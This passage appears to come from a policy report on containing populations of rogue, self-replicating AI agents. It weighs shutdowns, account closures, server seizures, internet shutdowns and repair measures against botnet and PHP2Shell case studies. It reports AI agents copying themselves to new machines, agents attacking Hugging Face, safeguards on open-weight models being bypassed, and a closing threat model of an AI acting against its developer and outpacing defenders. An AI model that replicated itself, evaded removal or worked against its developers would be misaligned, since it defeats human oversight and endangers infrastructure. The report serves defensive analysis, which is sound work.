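|---|---|---|---|
| A developer shuts down its own model | Which runs and saved versions to stop | Ownership of the machines | Copies of the weights that other people hold |
| A company closes accounts | Which customers are rogue agents | Its terms of service | Other companies, hijacked machines, private hardware |
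| Police seize servers or clean machines | Where the servers are and who runs them | Court orders, often in several countries | Countries that do not cooperate, operators who stay free |
| A government acts on the whole world | Little about individual copies | Nothing clear outside its own territory | Shielded or disconnected machines |

### Shutting a model down at its source

Removal is simplest for a developer that keeps its weights private, because it can refuse requests from every agent that uses the model, wherever the agents' programs are running. It needs no court order, and its records link each request to an account. It still has to notice the problem and find every version in use, which took OpenAI ten days in July.

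A developer cannot shut off an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The developer can delete the download page and stop running the model on its own servers, but the downloaded copies work without contacting the developer, and anyone who has one can pass it on. Withdrawing a closed model therefore helps only while open-weight models are too weak to replace it.

That period is short. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber ability scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. That model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on slightly older models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts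 the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

If a closed model proved dangerous enough to withdraw, people could probably download one with similar hacking skills about half a year after its release. Claude Opus 4.6, which copied a model to a new machine in 81% of Palisade's attempts, came out in February 2026. If the same lag applies to replication, open-weight models reached that level by about September. This inference is rough because replication also takes skills that a cyber index may not measure.

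Developers of open-weight models can train them to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get around the training. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so the comparison needs some caution. Epoch's ranking does independently support their claims about GLM-5.3's ability.

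### Closing accounts

Companies can also cut off a rogue AI population's supplies one account at a time, without going to court. Detection is the hard part, because a company that tries to catch more agents will also cut off more honest customers.

Attempts to disrupt online crime and abuse offer some evidence of how well removal works. Booters are websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks, which flood someone's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. In 2017 PayPal closed the accounts of many booters. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) notes that the booters' income dropped significantly and that their operators switched to cryptocurrency. It also mentions an online harassment forum that several technology companies tried to shut down in late 2022. The companies acted quickly and competently, but the forum recovered after a few months.

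In the growth model, closing the accounts of copies running on rented servers raises the removal rate r. It should also lower p, the rate at which copies rent new servers, because each replacement needs another identity and another way to pay. PayPal's experience suggests that the effect on p fades once the customer finds a supplier who asks fewer questions. Closing accounts works poorly against agents on hijacked machines, because the account belongs to the victim.

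### Seizing the operators' servers

Police can act against people and companies that would never cooperate voluntarily, but they need evidence first. Before the largest operation against booters, researchers tested the working sites every week and ranked them by size, while police bought attacks to confirm that the services were illegal. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. In a second wave on 5 May 2023, police seized the addresses of 11 booters, nine of which had already lost an address in the first wave.

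Vu and colleagues, some of whom had helped the police prepare, measured the results. They ran the page that appeared when someone tried to visit a seized site, which let them count the visitors. They also compared four sets of attack records, including data from decoy machines and the booters' own published totals, and used a statistical model to account for trends and seasons.

| | First wave | Second wave |
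|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Down 20–40%, for six weeks at most | No significant change |

Even the six weeks may overstate the operation's effect, since attacks often decrease around Christmas anyway. The researchers had worked with the police, but bias towards the police is unlikely to explain a result they would hardly have wanted.

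The booters came back because most of their operators were still free. Police had arrested seven people at the time of the first wave, and an operator who has lost only a web address can buy another within hours. Operators also moved out of reach. The share of seized addresses registered in the United States fell from 88% in the first wave to 69% in the second, although the second figure is based on only 13 addresses.

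The booters that returned after the first wave of seizures could not have restored the old volume of attacks by themselves, because they attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the seized sites had before. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters took over the customers, or that the customers found other ways to attack. This resembles what ecologists call secondary invasion. Misconfigured devices also helped attacks recover. Many booter attacks bounce traffic off these devices to amplify it, and seizing a website does not fix them.

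Criminals have recovered from more forceful operations. Emotet was a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals control, and its operators sold other gangs access to the computers. In January 2021 an international police operation took control of its servers, and in April the police used them to make infected machines delete the program. Emotet returned ten months after the takedown, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version of it on computers that TrickBot already controlled. It could return because people with its code were still active and had a supply of compromised machines on which to restart it. LockBit, a criminal group that locks victims' files and demands a ransom, resurfaced a week after police disrupted it in 2024.

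### Cleaning the machines

Police can also delete malicious software from victims' computers. In early 2021 several hacking groups exploited previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that organisations use to run their own email. They installed web shells, which are small scripts that let an intruder return and give the server commands. Microsoft published a patch in March, and owners cleaned thousands of servers, but hundreds still had web shells at the end of the month.

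In April the FBI got court permission to remove the web shells that one early group had left on servers in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* describes how agents sent a command through each web shell that made the server delete only that shell. They did not install the patch or look for other malicious software. The FBI tried to notify the owners afterwards by emailing those whose addresses it could find and asking internet providers to tell the rest.

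This operation consisted almost entirely of removal. It left the original weakness in place on any server that its owner had not patched, so another group could have broken in the next day. The announcement came too soon to show how often that happened. The operation therefore shows that authorities can clean machines quickly without their owners' help, but not that the machines stayed clean.

The method also depended on the web shell accepting the FBI's commands. A rogue agent could reject commands from strangers, or patch the vulnerability it had used to get in. Defenders would then have to break into the machine another way or ask its owner to turn it off.

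Conficker is the best evidence of what happens when a worm's operators leave but the machines stay vulnerable. It began spreading through Windows computers in November 2008, just after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used. A third of machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. Conficker also disabled Windows updates and popular antivirus programs, making the computers it infected even more vulnerable.

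Infected machines checked 250 new web addresses each day for orders. The defenders had to block every address, because the criminals needed to register only one. A group of companies and researchers did this well enough to cut the criminals off from most of the botnet, although two small mistakes in March 2009 let the criminals update some machines. The new version could choose from 50,000 addresses a day. The defenders kept up, and the criminals eventually abandoned the botnet.

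The defenders directed the blocked addresses to their own servers, known as sinkholes, which recorded every infected machine that connected. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used these records to follow infections in 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. Because one machine can appear under several internet addresses, they counted addresses by the hour to reduce double counting. For each country, they estimated how fast infections grew, how high they peaked and how fast they declined.

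Nearly a million machines were still infected with Conficker at the end. In the median country, infections peaked around the end of 2010, two years after the patch, and then fell by 37% a year. In many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, so people with infected computers were apparently less likely than others to replace their machines.

Seven of the countries had national programmes that helped internet providers warn customers and clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections declined faster there. Most infected machines were on the networks that these programmes covered, and participants in Germany and the Netherlands said that providers had received the Conficker data. Some providers may have decided that removing a worm that nobody controlled was not worth the expense. Two North American providers that did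 warn customers said that some ignored repeated messages and others had their machines reinfected soon after cleaning.

Cleaning a computer did not necessarily protect it from reinfection. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, made a "vaccination" tool after organisations reported that cleaned machines caught Conficker again when restarted. Across countries, technological development and the share of unlicensed software together explained 78% of the variation in peak infection rates among users of vulnerable Windows versions. People with unlicensed copies often turn off automatic updates for fear that an update will disable their software. Countries differ in many other ways, but these correlations are consistent with the worm's reliance on unpatched computers.

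Conficker's long survival is evidence against voluntary repair as much as against removal, because many owners used neither the free patch nor the free cleaning tools.

### What a surviving copy could do

Conficker's decline shows how slow removal can be when it depends on the owners of infected machines. The number of infections fell by only about 0.13% a day in the median country, whereas defenders in the growth model's main example removed 10% of copies a day. If defenders removed rogue agents at Conficker's rate, the population would keep growing as long as each copy produced more than one new copy in about two years. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Conficker's decline is net of reinfections and few people felt any urgency about removing a dormant worm.

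The million leftover infections did fairly little harm because they needed orders and never received any. In a botnet, people usually make the decisions and infected machines carry them out, so defenders can neutralise the machines by cutting their connection to the operators. Agents that run on their own weights have no such connection to cut, because each copy can choose its own targets and start further copies without an operator.

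A few survivors could therefore undo a large operation. If a raid missed ten copies with R at 1.6, the chance that all ten lines would die out would be about 1% (0.625¹⁰). At the example's growth rate of 6% a day, removing 90% of the copies sets the population back by 38 days, and removing 99% sets it back by 77 days. Each further tenfold reduction gains only another 38 days unless somebody also changes the conditions that let the copies spread.

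### What removal gains anyway

A delay of 38 days matters a lot if agents are draining bank accounts or shutting down hospitals. Removal acts immediately on harm that is already happening, whereas a patch doesn't help a computer that an intruder has already entered. One of the decoy networks in the booter study recorded about 45,000 attacks a week before the first wave and 25,000 after it, or roughly 120,000 fewer recorded attacks over six weeks. Christmas may explain part of the drop, but the operation probably kept many people connected over the holidays.

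Removal can also discourage people permanently. Almost half of the booters in the first wave never returned, and some operators advertised their code for sale or looked for other work. The operators who came back after both waves were presumably the most committed. The same deterrent applies to people who might help rogue agents by renting them servers or releasing new copies, but there is no reason to expect a rogue agent to stop because policing has intensified.

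The strongest argument for removal is that it does not need millions of owners to cooperate. After a month of warnings, free tools and a patch, hundreds of Exchange servers still had web shells on them. The FBI removed the shells it targeted in a single operation, without the owners' knowledge, according to SecurityWeek. Repair depends on persuading the people who have ignored every warning so far. A court order avoids that problem but takes away some of the owners' control over their own machines.

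This advantage shrinks when copies spread across many countries. The FBI's order covered computers in the United States. Police elsewhere would need approval from their own courts, and an agent could move its copies to places where no court would agree.

### Measures that cover the whole world

If ordinary removal failed against agents that threatened very large numbers of people, a government might consider acting on every computer at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines three ways of doing this. It covers only options that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice, and assumes a catastrophe much like the one in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), in which officials faced a simulated global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

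The most violent option is an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground. This very fast pulse produces sudden high voltages in wires and electronic parts. At its peak of 50,000 volts per metre, it would put about 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy many small components.

Buildings weaken the electromagnetic pulse considerably. Windowless metal siding cuts the field to about a tenth of its strength, and the walls of large data centres may offer similar protection. Each explosion also produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the upper atmosphere to recover.

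Long cables pick up more energy from an electromagnetic pulse than short ones, so the pulse might damage the electricity grid more than the computers inside a shielded building. Agents in a data centre with its own generators could keep running after nearby hospitals and water pumps lost power. Other nuclear states would see missiles launched without warning and might respond with their own. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option, and that cutting power to a data centre would be better when defenders know which one to target.

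The second option is to shut down the internet, to stop agents from copying themselves and coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways of doing it.

| Target | How the shutdown would work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, by which networks tell each other where to send data | The largest network companies withdraw their routes at the same time | Many of these companies are outside the United States |
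| The domain name system, which turns website names into numeric addresses | The 12 organisations that run its root servers switch them off | Stored copies keep working for about a day, and an AI can use numeric addresses |
| Physical connections | Crews disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | There are more than 1,000 exchange points, over 600 active or planned cables, and many private links |

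The domain name system is probably the easiest of these to attack, since nine of the 12 organisations have their headquarters in the United States and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But it exists mainly because people find names easier to remember than numbers, so losing it would hurt people more than it would hurt a capable agent with its own list of addresses. Disconnecting the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and some important cables could disrupt most traffic, but data would still travel by other routes.

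A shutdown also works best against the agents that are easiest to stop by other means. An agent that depends on a company's model would lose contact with it, but the company could have refused the agent's requests without disconnecting anyone else. An agent with its own weights would keep running on its host and could still attack other machines on the same local network. In the growth model, a shutdown temporarily reduces a, the number of hosts each copy can try. It could also reduce r, because defenders often use the internet to find and delete copies. Vermeer points out that people would have to organise the rest of the removal without the internet.

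Both measures would destroy much of what they are supposed to protect. Payments, emergency services and industrial controls rely on electricity and, increasingly, on the internet. A government that used either measure might reduce the number of agents but make it much harder to restore the services people need. It would also damage the defenders' own computers and communications, perhaps more than those of the agents. Either measure could make sense only if the agents would otherwise do more damage, and officials would have to judge that quickly and with poor information.

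The third option is to release other AI systems against the rogue ones. Vermeer describes two types. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing power with pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue agents. "Hunter/killer AI" would enter infected machines to find and delete the rogue agents.

Vermeer compares the vermin to an invasive pest that someone releases on purpose. Such releases can backfire. Scientists released cane toads in Australia in 1935 to eat beetles in sugar cane, but the toads spread across much of the north of the country and became a serious pest themselves. Digital vermin would also take processing power from the legitimate programs on each machine. A built-in kill switch could end the infestation after the crisis, but the rogue agents might find the switch and use it first.

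Hunter/killer AI would do less collateral damage if it worked. Its operators could also give it whole data centres, while the rogue agents would have to scavenge for compute. But it would be hard to control. A hunter may be too slow to catch its target if it has to wait for human approval, but if it can break into computers, copy itself and make its own decisions, it has most of the abilities that made the rogue agents dangerous. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options but calls them highly speculative, and nobody has shown that a hunter can be both effective and safe.

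Vermeer considered none of the three options reliable, partly because the study assumed that one country had to act alone and without preparation. Governments that had agreed on a plan beforehand could use local measures, such as isolating a network or cutting power to a data centre, in many places at once. These would do far less damage but would bring back the problem of detection, since someone would have to know where the agents were.

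## What would repair consist of, and what can it not reach?

Defenders have to find rogue agents before they can remove them, but a repair can work against copies that nobody has noticed. A hospital that patches its remote-access software keeps out both rogue agents and human criminals, without having to know which is trying to get in. However, repairs have to be made in a very large number of places, many of which belong to people with little time or money for the work.

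Repairs to computers, and limits on who can use them, can slow the growth of a rogue AI population. Repairs to power, water and communications mostly reduce the harm it can do. Repairs to institutions affect both, because institutions have to order and pay for the other repairs.

### Open servers and rented ones

The easiest repair is to change a default setting. The developers of Ollama, the program that runs the 175,000 exposed model servers, could make it create a password as soon as a user opens the server to outside connections. The user would then need a minute or two to copy the password into any software that needs the model.

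Default settings matter because many people never change them. The United Kingdom has relied on this since April 2024, when a law took effect banning makers of internet-connected consumer products from giving every unit the same easily guessed password. Nobody has measured how much requiring a password by default would reduce the number of open model servers. It would not protect a server whose owner never installs the new version, and some owners would switch the password off because they found it inconvenient.

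For rented servers, the nearest thing to repair is making it harder for an agent to become a customer. A hosting company can ask for an identity document, check that a business customer exists, and refuse payment methods that hide the payer. Banks already make similar checks under laws against money laundering. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

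In the growth model, these checks lower p, the rate of copying onto rented servers. They are easiest to justify for very large orders. But an agent could rent enough hardware to run a small model for $1–2 an hour, and a student might place the same kind of order. Checks limited to large orders would miss the agent, while checks on every order would also affect many honest customers.

Suppose a hosting company has a million customers, 100 of them rogue agents, and its check catches 90% of the agents but wrongly blocks 1% of the honest customers. The check would block 90 agents and nearly 10,000 honest customers. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is hard to avoid when honest customers are so much more common. Allowing appeals would help the honest customers, but it would also give the agents a second try. Some lawful customers, such as journalists working under a hostile government,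 have good reasons to stay anonymous.

Agents could also use stolen documents or pay a person to open the account, so identity checks would probably have only a partial effect, as PayPal's action against booters did.

Governments could go further and track the chips themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposes that states track high-end AI chips and keep them away from dangerous users, much as they do with the materials for nuclear weapons. It suggests building features into the chips that could confirm their location and disable them in unauthorised places. Tracking chips is repair because it makes compute harder to obtain secretly, but disabling a chip on which an agent is already running would be removal.

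A US rule on remote use of chips took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The rule responds to competition with China, and any effect on rogue AI would be a by-product. But it gives data centre owners a reason to find out who is using their machines, which would also help them spot an AI agent behind a shell company.

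Chip tracking and the new rule would do little about models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards, because people already own so many of these cards. The controls would mainly limit populations that need the largest models.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

AI-assisted patching had a large public test in October 2026, when the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, released emergency patches for two critical flaws. Under the right conditions, either flaw let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in. Security specialists called the pair PHP2Shell. The known attackers were people, some of them using AI tools, so the case is about repair in general, not rogue AI.

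The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains how the flaws arose. PHP limits how much memory a request to a website may use. If a request hit the limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid, which corrupted its memory. The second flaw was that, after a serious error, PHP could keep using memory that had belonged to an earlier request.

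A developer had noticed the first signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024, while fixing something an outside audit had found. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it. Every proposed fix had a disadvantage, such as breaking existing software or giving attackers a new way to crash servers. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation describes the delay as "a structural failure" and also blames a lack of staff. The team is now moving to majority decisions.

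AI made the problem urgent. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at Calif, a security company auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme, reported a way to run commands on servers. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) credits Calif's success partly to AI. The foundation's security staff then put the fix ahead of everything else, eventually working weekends and around the clock, and the patches came out ten weeks after the reports.

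AI also added to the PHP team's workload. The team published 15 vulnerabilities between July and mid-October, and worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI tools helped the team check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person still made every decision and worked on every patch.

The plan was to give the patches to the largest web hosts first and tell everyone else later, so that much of the internet would be safe before attackers learned of the flaws. On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online. PHP's developers released the patches the next day.

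Some attackers knew about the flaw before it was announced. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it. By the next day it had counted millions, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). The operators of Mirai, a long-running family of botnets, also joined the attacks, according to *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026).

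Very few of these attempts worked. As of 22 October, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen no successful break-ins. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts on the company's decoy servers by 28 October and two confirmed successes, both from the same address. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports 35 successes on another researcher's decoys, but he had set them up to be easy to exploit.

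### Why so little happened, and who was left out

Whittaker thinks giving the large hosts an early fix probably saved many servers. That would be a marked improvement on the patching before Code Red. A few big hosting companies can patch a large part of the web in days because each looks after so many sites. Repair is much faster when it depends on a few professionals rather than millions of separate owners.

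Luck also played a part, because the flaws were hard to exploit. The deputy head of Germany's cybersecurity agency said the agency had expected attackers to move much faster. The difficulty may not hold attackers back for long. One researcher told reporters that his team had built a working attack in less than a day. The security company Trail of Bits says it has an unpublished one that works on servers with ordinary settings, and SC Media UK quotes a specialist who expects "a much bigger mess" if someone turns such an attack against ordinary WordPress sites. Nobody can say how much of the quiet in October came from the patches and how much from the difficulty of the attack.

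Some real break-ins followed. On 25 October an attacker with suspected links to China took full control of 25 servers, three of them in a network affiliated with the US government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes how the attacker chose the servers.

| Step | Machines left |
|---|---|
| Search for firewalls whose management page is open to the internet | About 19,000 |
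| Keep those that reveal their software version | About 5,000 |
| Keep those in four chosen countries that run PHP 8.0.30 | 240 |
| Take full control | 25 |

The attacker entered these organisations through their firewalls, the devices that filter traffic to protect a network. The official PHP patches could not have helped them. According to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, PHP 8.1 and older versions get no official fix. The owners had to wait for the firewall's manufacturer to supply a fix, and some of them probably did not know the device contained PHP.

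The attacker also needed a second flaw, in the Linux operating system, which had been public since May, to take full control of each machine. A firewall with an up-to-date version of Linux would have limited the damage even with the PHP flaw still open, which is a good reason to fix minor flaws that seem harmless on their own.

In response, banks and airlines in Japan took services offline as a precaution, so their customers lost access without any known break-in. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. This is hard to settle because the precautions may be part of the reason so little happened. Many servers were still unpatched at the end of October, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, reports a further serious flaw that did not get an emergency patch.

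### Familiar weaknesses

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined security-testing tools with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. In the NCSC's view, ordinary repair through good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

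The NCSC's reasoning, as reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), is that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave the agents no ability a typical attacker lacked. The agents were faster, cheaper and more persistent, so organisations that neglected the basics had less room for error. In ecological terms, the agents behaved like passengers, exploiting weaknesses that already existed.

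This is strong support for repair, but it rests on the judgement of experienced investigators. Nobody has compared similar organisations with and without good practice. The evidence also concerns attackers who took the easiest route. If most organisations did the basics well, attackers would have to use more difficult methods, and future attacks might look different from past ones.

The NCSC's tone has become more urgent. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published in December, argues that progress in the most advanced models changes the risks for every organisation. The volume of patches is already very large, whether or not AI will find flaws faster than people can patch them. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that NCSC head Richard Horne said in November that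 the Linux project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month.

Many organisations don't follow good practice, even though it works well. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) attributes this to years of "tech on the cheap". Old equipment is expensive to replace, and an organisation that delays usually suffers no harm for a while.

### Power, water and communications

Infrastructure needs a different sort of repair, because a town still needs water while engineers look for the intruder. The usual measures are to separate the computers that run the equipment from the rest of the network, keep a way to operate it manually, and have spare capacity.

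An attack on Ukraine's electricity grid in December 2015 tested the first two. The attackers sent infected emails to office staff at three distribution companies, stole passwords, and used them to get from the office networks to the systems that controlled the substations. They then switched off the power to about 225,000 customers. Stricter separation between the networks might have prevented the blackout. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the training organisation SANS and an American information-sharing centre for the electricity industry, describes how staff restored the supply within hours by operating the equipment by hand.

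Separation limits the connections between an office network and a control network. A water company can install a link that physically carries data in only one direction, so that engineers see readings from the pumps but nobody can send commands back. This costs money, and a technician who could once adjust a pump from home now has to drive to it. Companies therefore tend to add exceptions for remote maintenance and software updates. OpenAI's sandboxes had the same problem on a smaller scale because they were linked to Artifactory.

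An attack may also stop a company's operations without reaching its control network. In May 2021 criminals locked files in the office systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution, and filling stations in several states ran out of petrol. It needed a way to keep operating safely without its office computers.

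Manual operation requires staff who know how to do it and equipment that allows it. The Ukrainian companies had both. A newer grid may have fewer people and more automation, so its owners would have to pay for drills and for switches that they hope never to use. Spare capacity also ties up money until it is needed, but a large transformer can take more than a year to replace, so a spare in a warehouse could save a city months of trouble.

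The main value of these measures is the time they give defenders. If hospitals and pumps can run without the network, officials can disconnect it to hunt for agents without putting as many lives at risk.

### Officials in a simulated attack

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise gives some idea of how officials might use that time. RAND ran it four times from spring 2025, with different participants each time. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. Each two-hour session simulated a meeting of the president's senior national security advisers.

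In the first half, participants learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread worldwide and begun taking over factories. They had to recommend a response at each stage.

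They had the most trouble with attribution. Smith and colleagues report that the favoured response depended on the suspect, and that some responses ruled each other out.

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act quickly to forestall China elsewhere, for example around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
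| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the spread |

A government that guessed wrong about who was responsible could start a confrontation with the country whose help it most needed. The participants therefore looked for "no-regret options", measures that would make sense whoever it was. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to stop dangerous robots and vehicles. Strengthening defences is a form of repair. Removal is harder to count as a no-regret option, since shutting down agents on foreign computers could look like an attack if the agents turned out to belong to a foreign state.

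Participants also did not know what to switch off. They wanted a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure but had to use the government's general list of critical sectors. They doubted that the government could shut down selected machines, because private companies own most of them and foreign companies make many. Some suggested building shutdown switches into robots and vehicles. Two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights, and others asked whether a switch would still work on a machine that an agent controlled. A switch that works by radio or over the internet could also give an agent a new way to turn off machines that people need.

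Most of what the participants asked for has to exist before a crisis starts. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, communications that agents could not intercept, and a private channel to the Chinese government. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread as far as in the scenario.

The exercise is good evidence of what officials would find confusing but poor evidence of what would work. The researchers wrote the scenario, including how far the agents had spread, and nobody could test a recommendation on real machines. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which participants already have some of the missing tools.

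### Who can stop a system, and who has to be told

Repairing an institution often means deciding in advance who may do what. On 27 June, for example, on-call staff at OpenAI let a test continue. A clear rule could have specified who had the authority to stop it and required a reason for letting it run. OpenAI's new rule for pausing runs is similar. The drawback is that false alarms will sometimes stop useful work.

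The question is harder when the machines belong to someone else. In the United States, the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one. It is far from clear that a rogue AI under no state's control would count as either, and officials might need days to establish that it was a rogue AI. A law written for this case could specify who may order a data centre to disconnect, for how long, and who compensates its customers. It would also need safeguards to stop a government from using it to silence a critic's website.

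Reporting laws are meant to ensure that officials learn about a problem while they can still act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require large developers to report within 72 hours.

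How useful these deadlines are depends on how fast the population grows. In the growth model's first example, a population grows by about 20% in 72 hours and reaches about two and a half times its original size in 15 days. In the example where agents create many new openings, it grows roughly sixtyfold in 72 hours. A report that arrives at the deadline would be useful in the first case but almost useless in the second. The deadlines also count only from when the developer knows about the incident, and OpenAI did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the agents had lost access.

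The definitions also leave gaps. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. The law separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round safeguards. Both laws apply to developers, so neither requires a hosting company to report a strange agent it finds on its servers. A report to a state office doesn't protect anyone until the office warns the owners of vulnerable machines.

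Checks on payments can reduce a population's income from fraud. A company can confirm a request for money by calling a phone number it already has, because an agent may be able to imitate a manager's voice. Banks can also delay suspicious transfers. Since October 2024, UK banks have been allowed to hold such a payment for up to 72 extra hours while they investigate, which is inconvenient when the payment is legitimate, such as one for a house purchase. Neither measure affects what the population earns from honest work.

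### Machines that nobody repairs

Some hosts have no owner whom defenders can reach. An old computer may still be running in a cupboard years after the person who set it up left the company, and a home user may not know that a model server is open to the internet. The Conficker worm survived for years on machines like these.

Internet providers can sometimes reach the owner when nobody else can. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues worked with a provider whose customers had devices infected with Mirai. Some customers received only an email, which made no observable difference. The provider quarantined others, sending their connection to a page of instructions until they had dealt with the problem. Within 14 days, 92% of the infections in this group were gone, a much better result than the national programmes against Conficker achieved. But Mirai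 was easy to clear, because restarting a device deleted it. A provider that disconnects homes also risks cutting off someone's telephone or medical alarm.

Patches will always lag somewhat, because careful organisations test them before installing them. Automatic updates shorten the delay but create another risk. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at hospitals and airlines. An agent that took over such an update service could reach all those computers at once.

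Widely shared software carries this risk in general. Because so many sites use PHP, one fix to it can protect much of the web, but one flaw can endanger them all. In the growth model, such a flaw makes v jump everywhere on the same day. Organisations could reduce the risk by using more varied software, but a small company that chooses an obscure program may get one that nobody checks. For most organisations, popular software with quick updates is probably safer, as long as the most important services keep a backup that does not depend on it.

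### Repair without rogue AI

These expenses would be hard to justify by the danger of rogue AI alone, since no population of escaped agents exists and nobody knows how likely one is. But much of the work is worth doing anyway. The NCSC's advice is aimed at human attackers, and patching a server makes it safer from them too. Manual controls and spare equipment also help after storms and mistakes. In April 2025, most of Spain and Portugal lost electricity after grid voltages rose out of control, and engineers restarted the system partly with hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power. Those plants would be just as useful after an attack by agents.

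This argument works better for some repairs than for others. Backups and patches would pay for themselves in many organisations even if no AI ever escaped. Chip tracking does nothing about storms and little about ordinary crime, so its value depends more on how serious one considers the threat from rogue AI or competition between states. Identity checks on everyone who rents a server fall in between, because they would hinder some criminals but place a real burden on lawful customers.

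A repair that benefits many organisations can also be harder to fund, because each of them can leave the others to pay for it. Whittaker reports that PHP is receiving more bug reports while the number of people who work on it has stayed about the same, and that large technology companies do not pay for their share of its use.

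## Would a more capable AI make its own openings?

Repair works best against passengers, because they depend on damage that something else has done. The grasses in the Garry oak meadows did not put out the fires that had kept the land open, or plough up the rest of the savanna. A capable enough AI might make its own openings by finding flaws that nobody knew about, deceiving the people who hold the passwords, and weakening the institutions that order repairs. It would then be a driver, and fixing known weaknesses would do little to stop it.

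### The objection in steps

The argument against relying on repair has five steps.

1. Developers will build AI systems that are much better than human experts at hacking, planning and persuasion.
2. At least one of these systems will act against its developer's intentions.
3. It will find or create openings faster than defenders can close them, even though defenders will have AI too.
4. The openings will bring it so many machines, so much money and so much influence that nobody can stop it.
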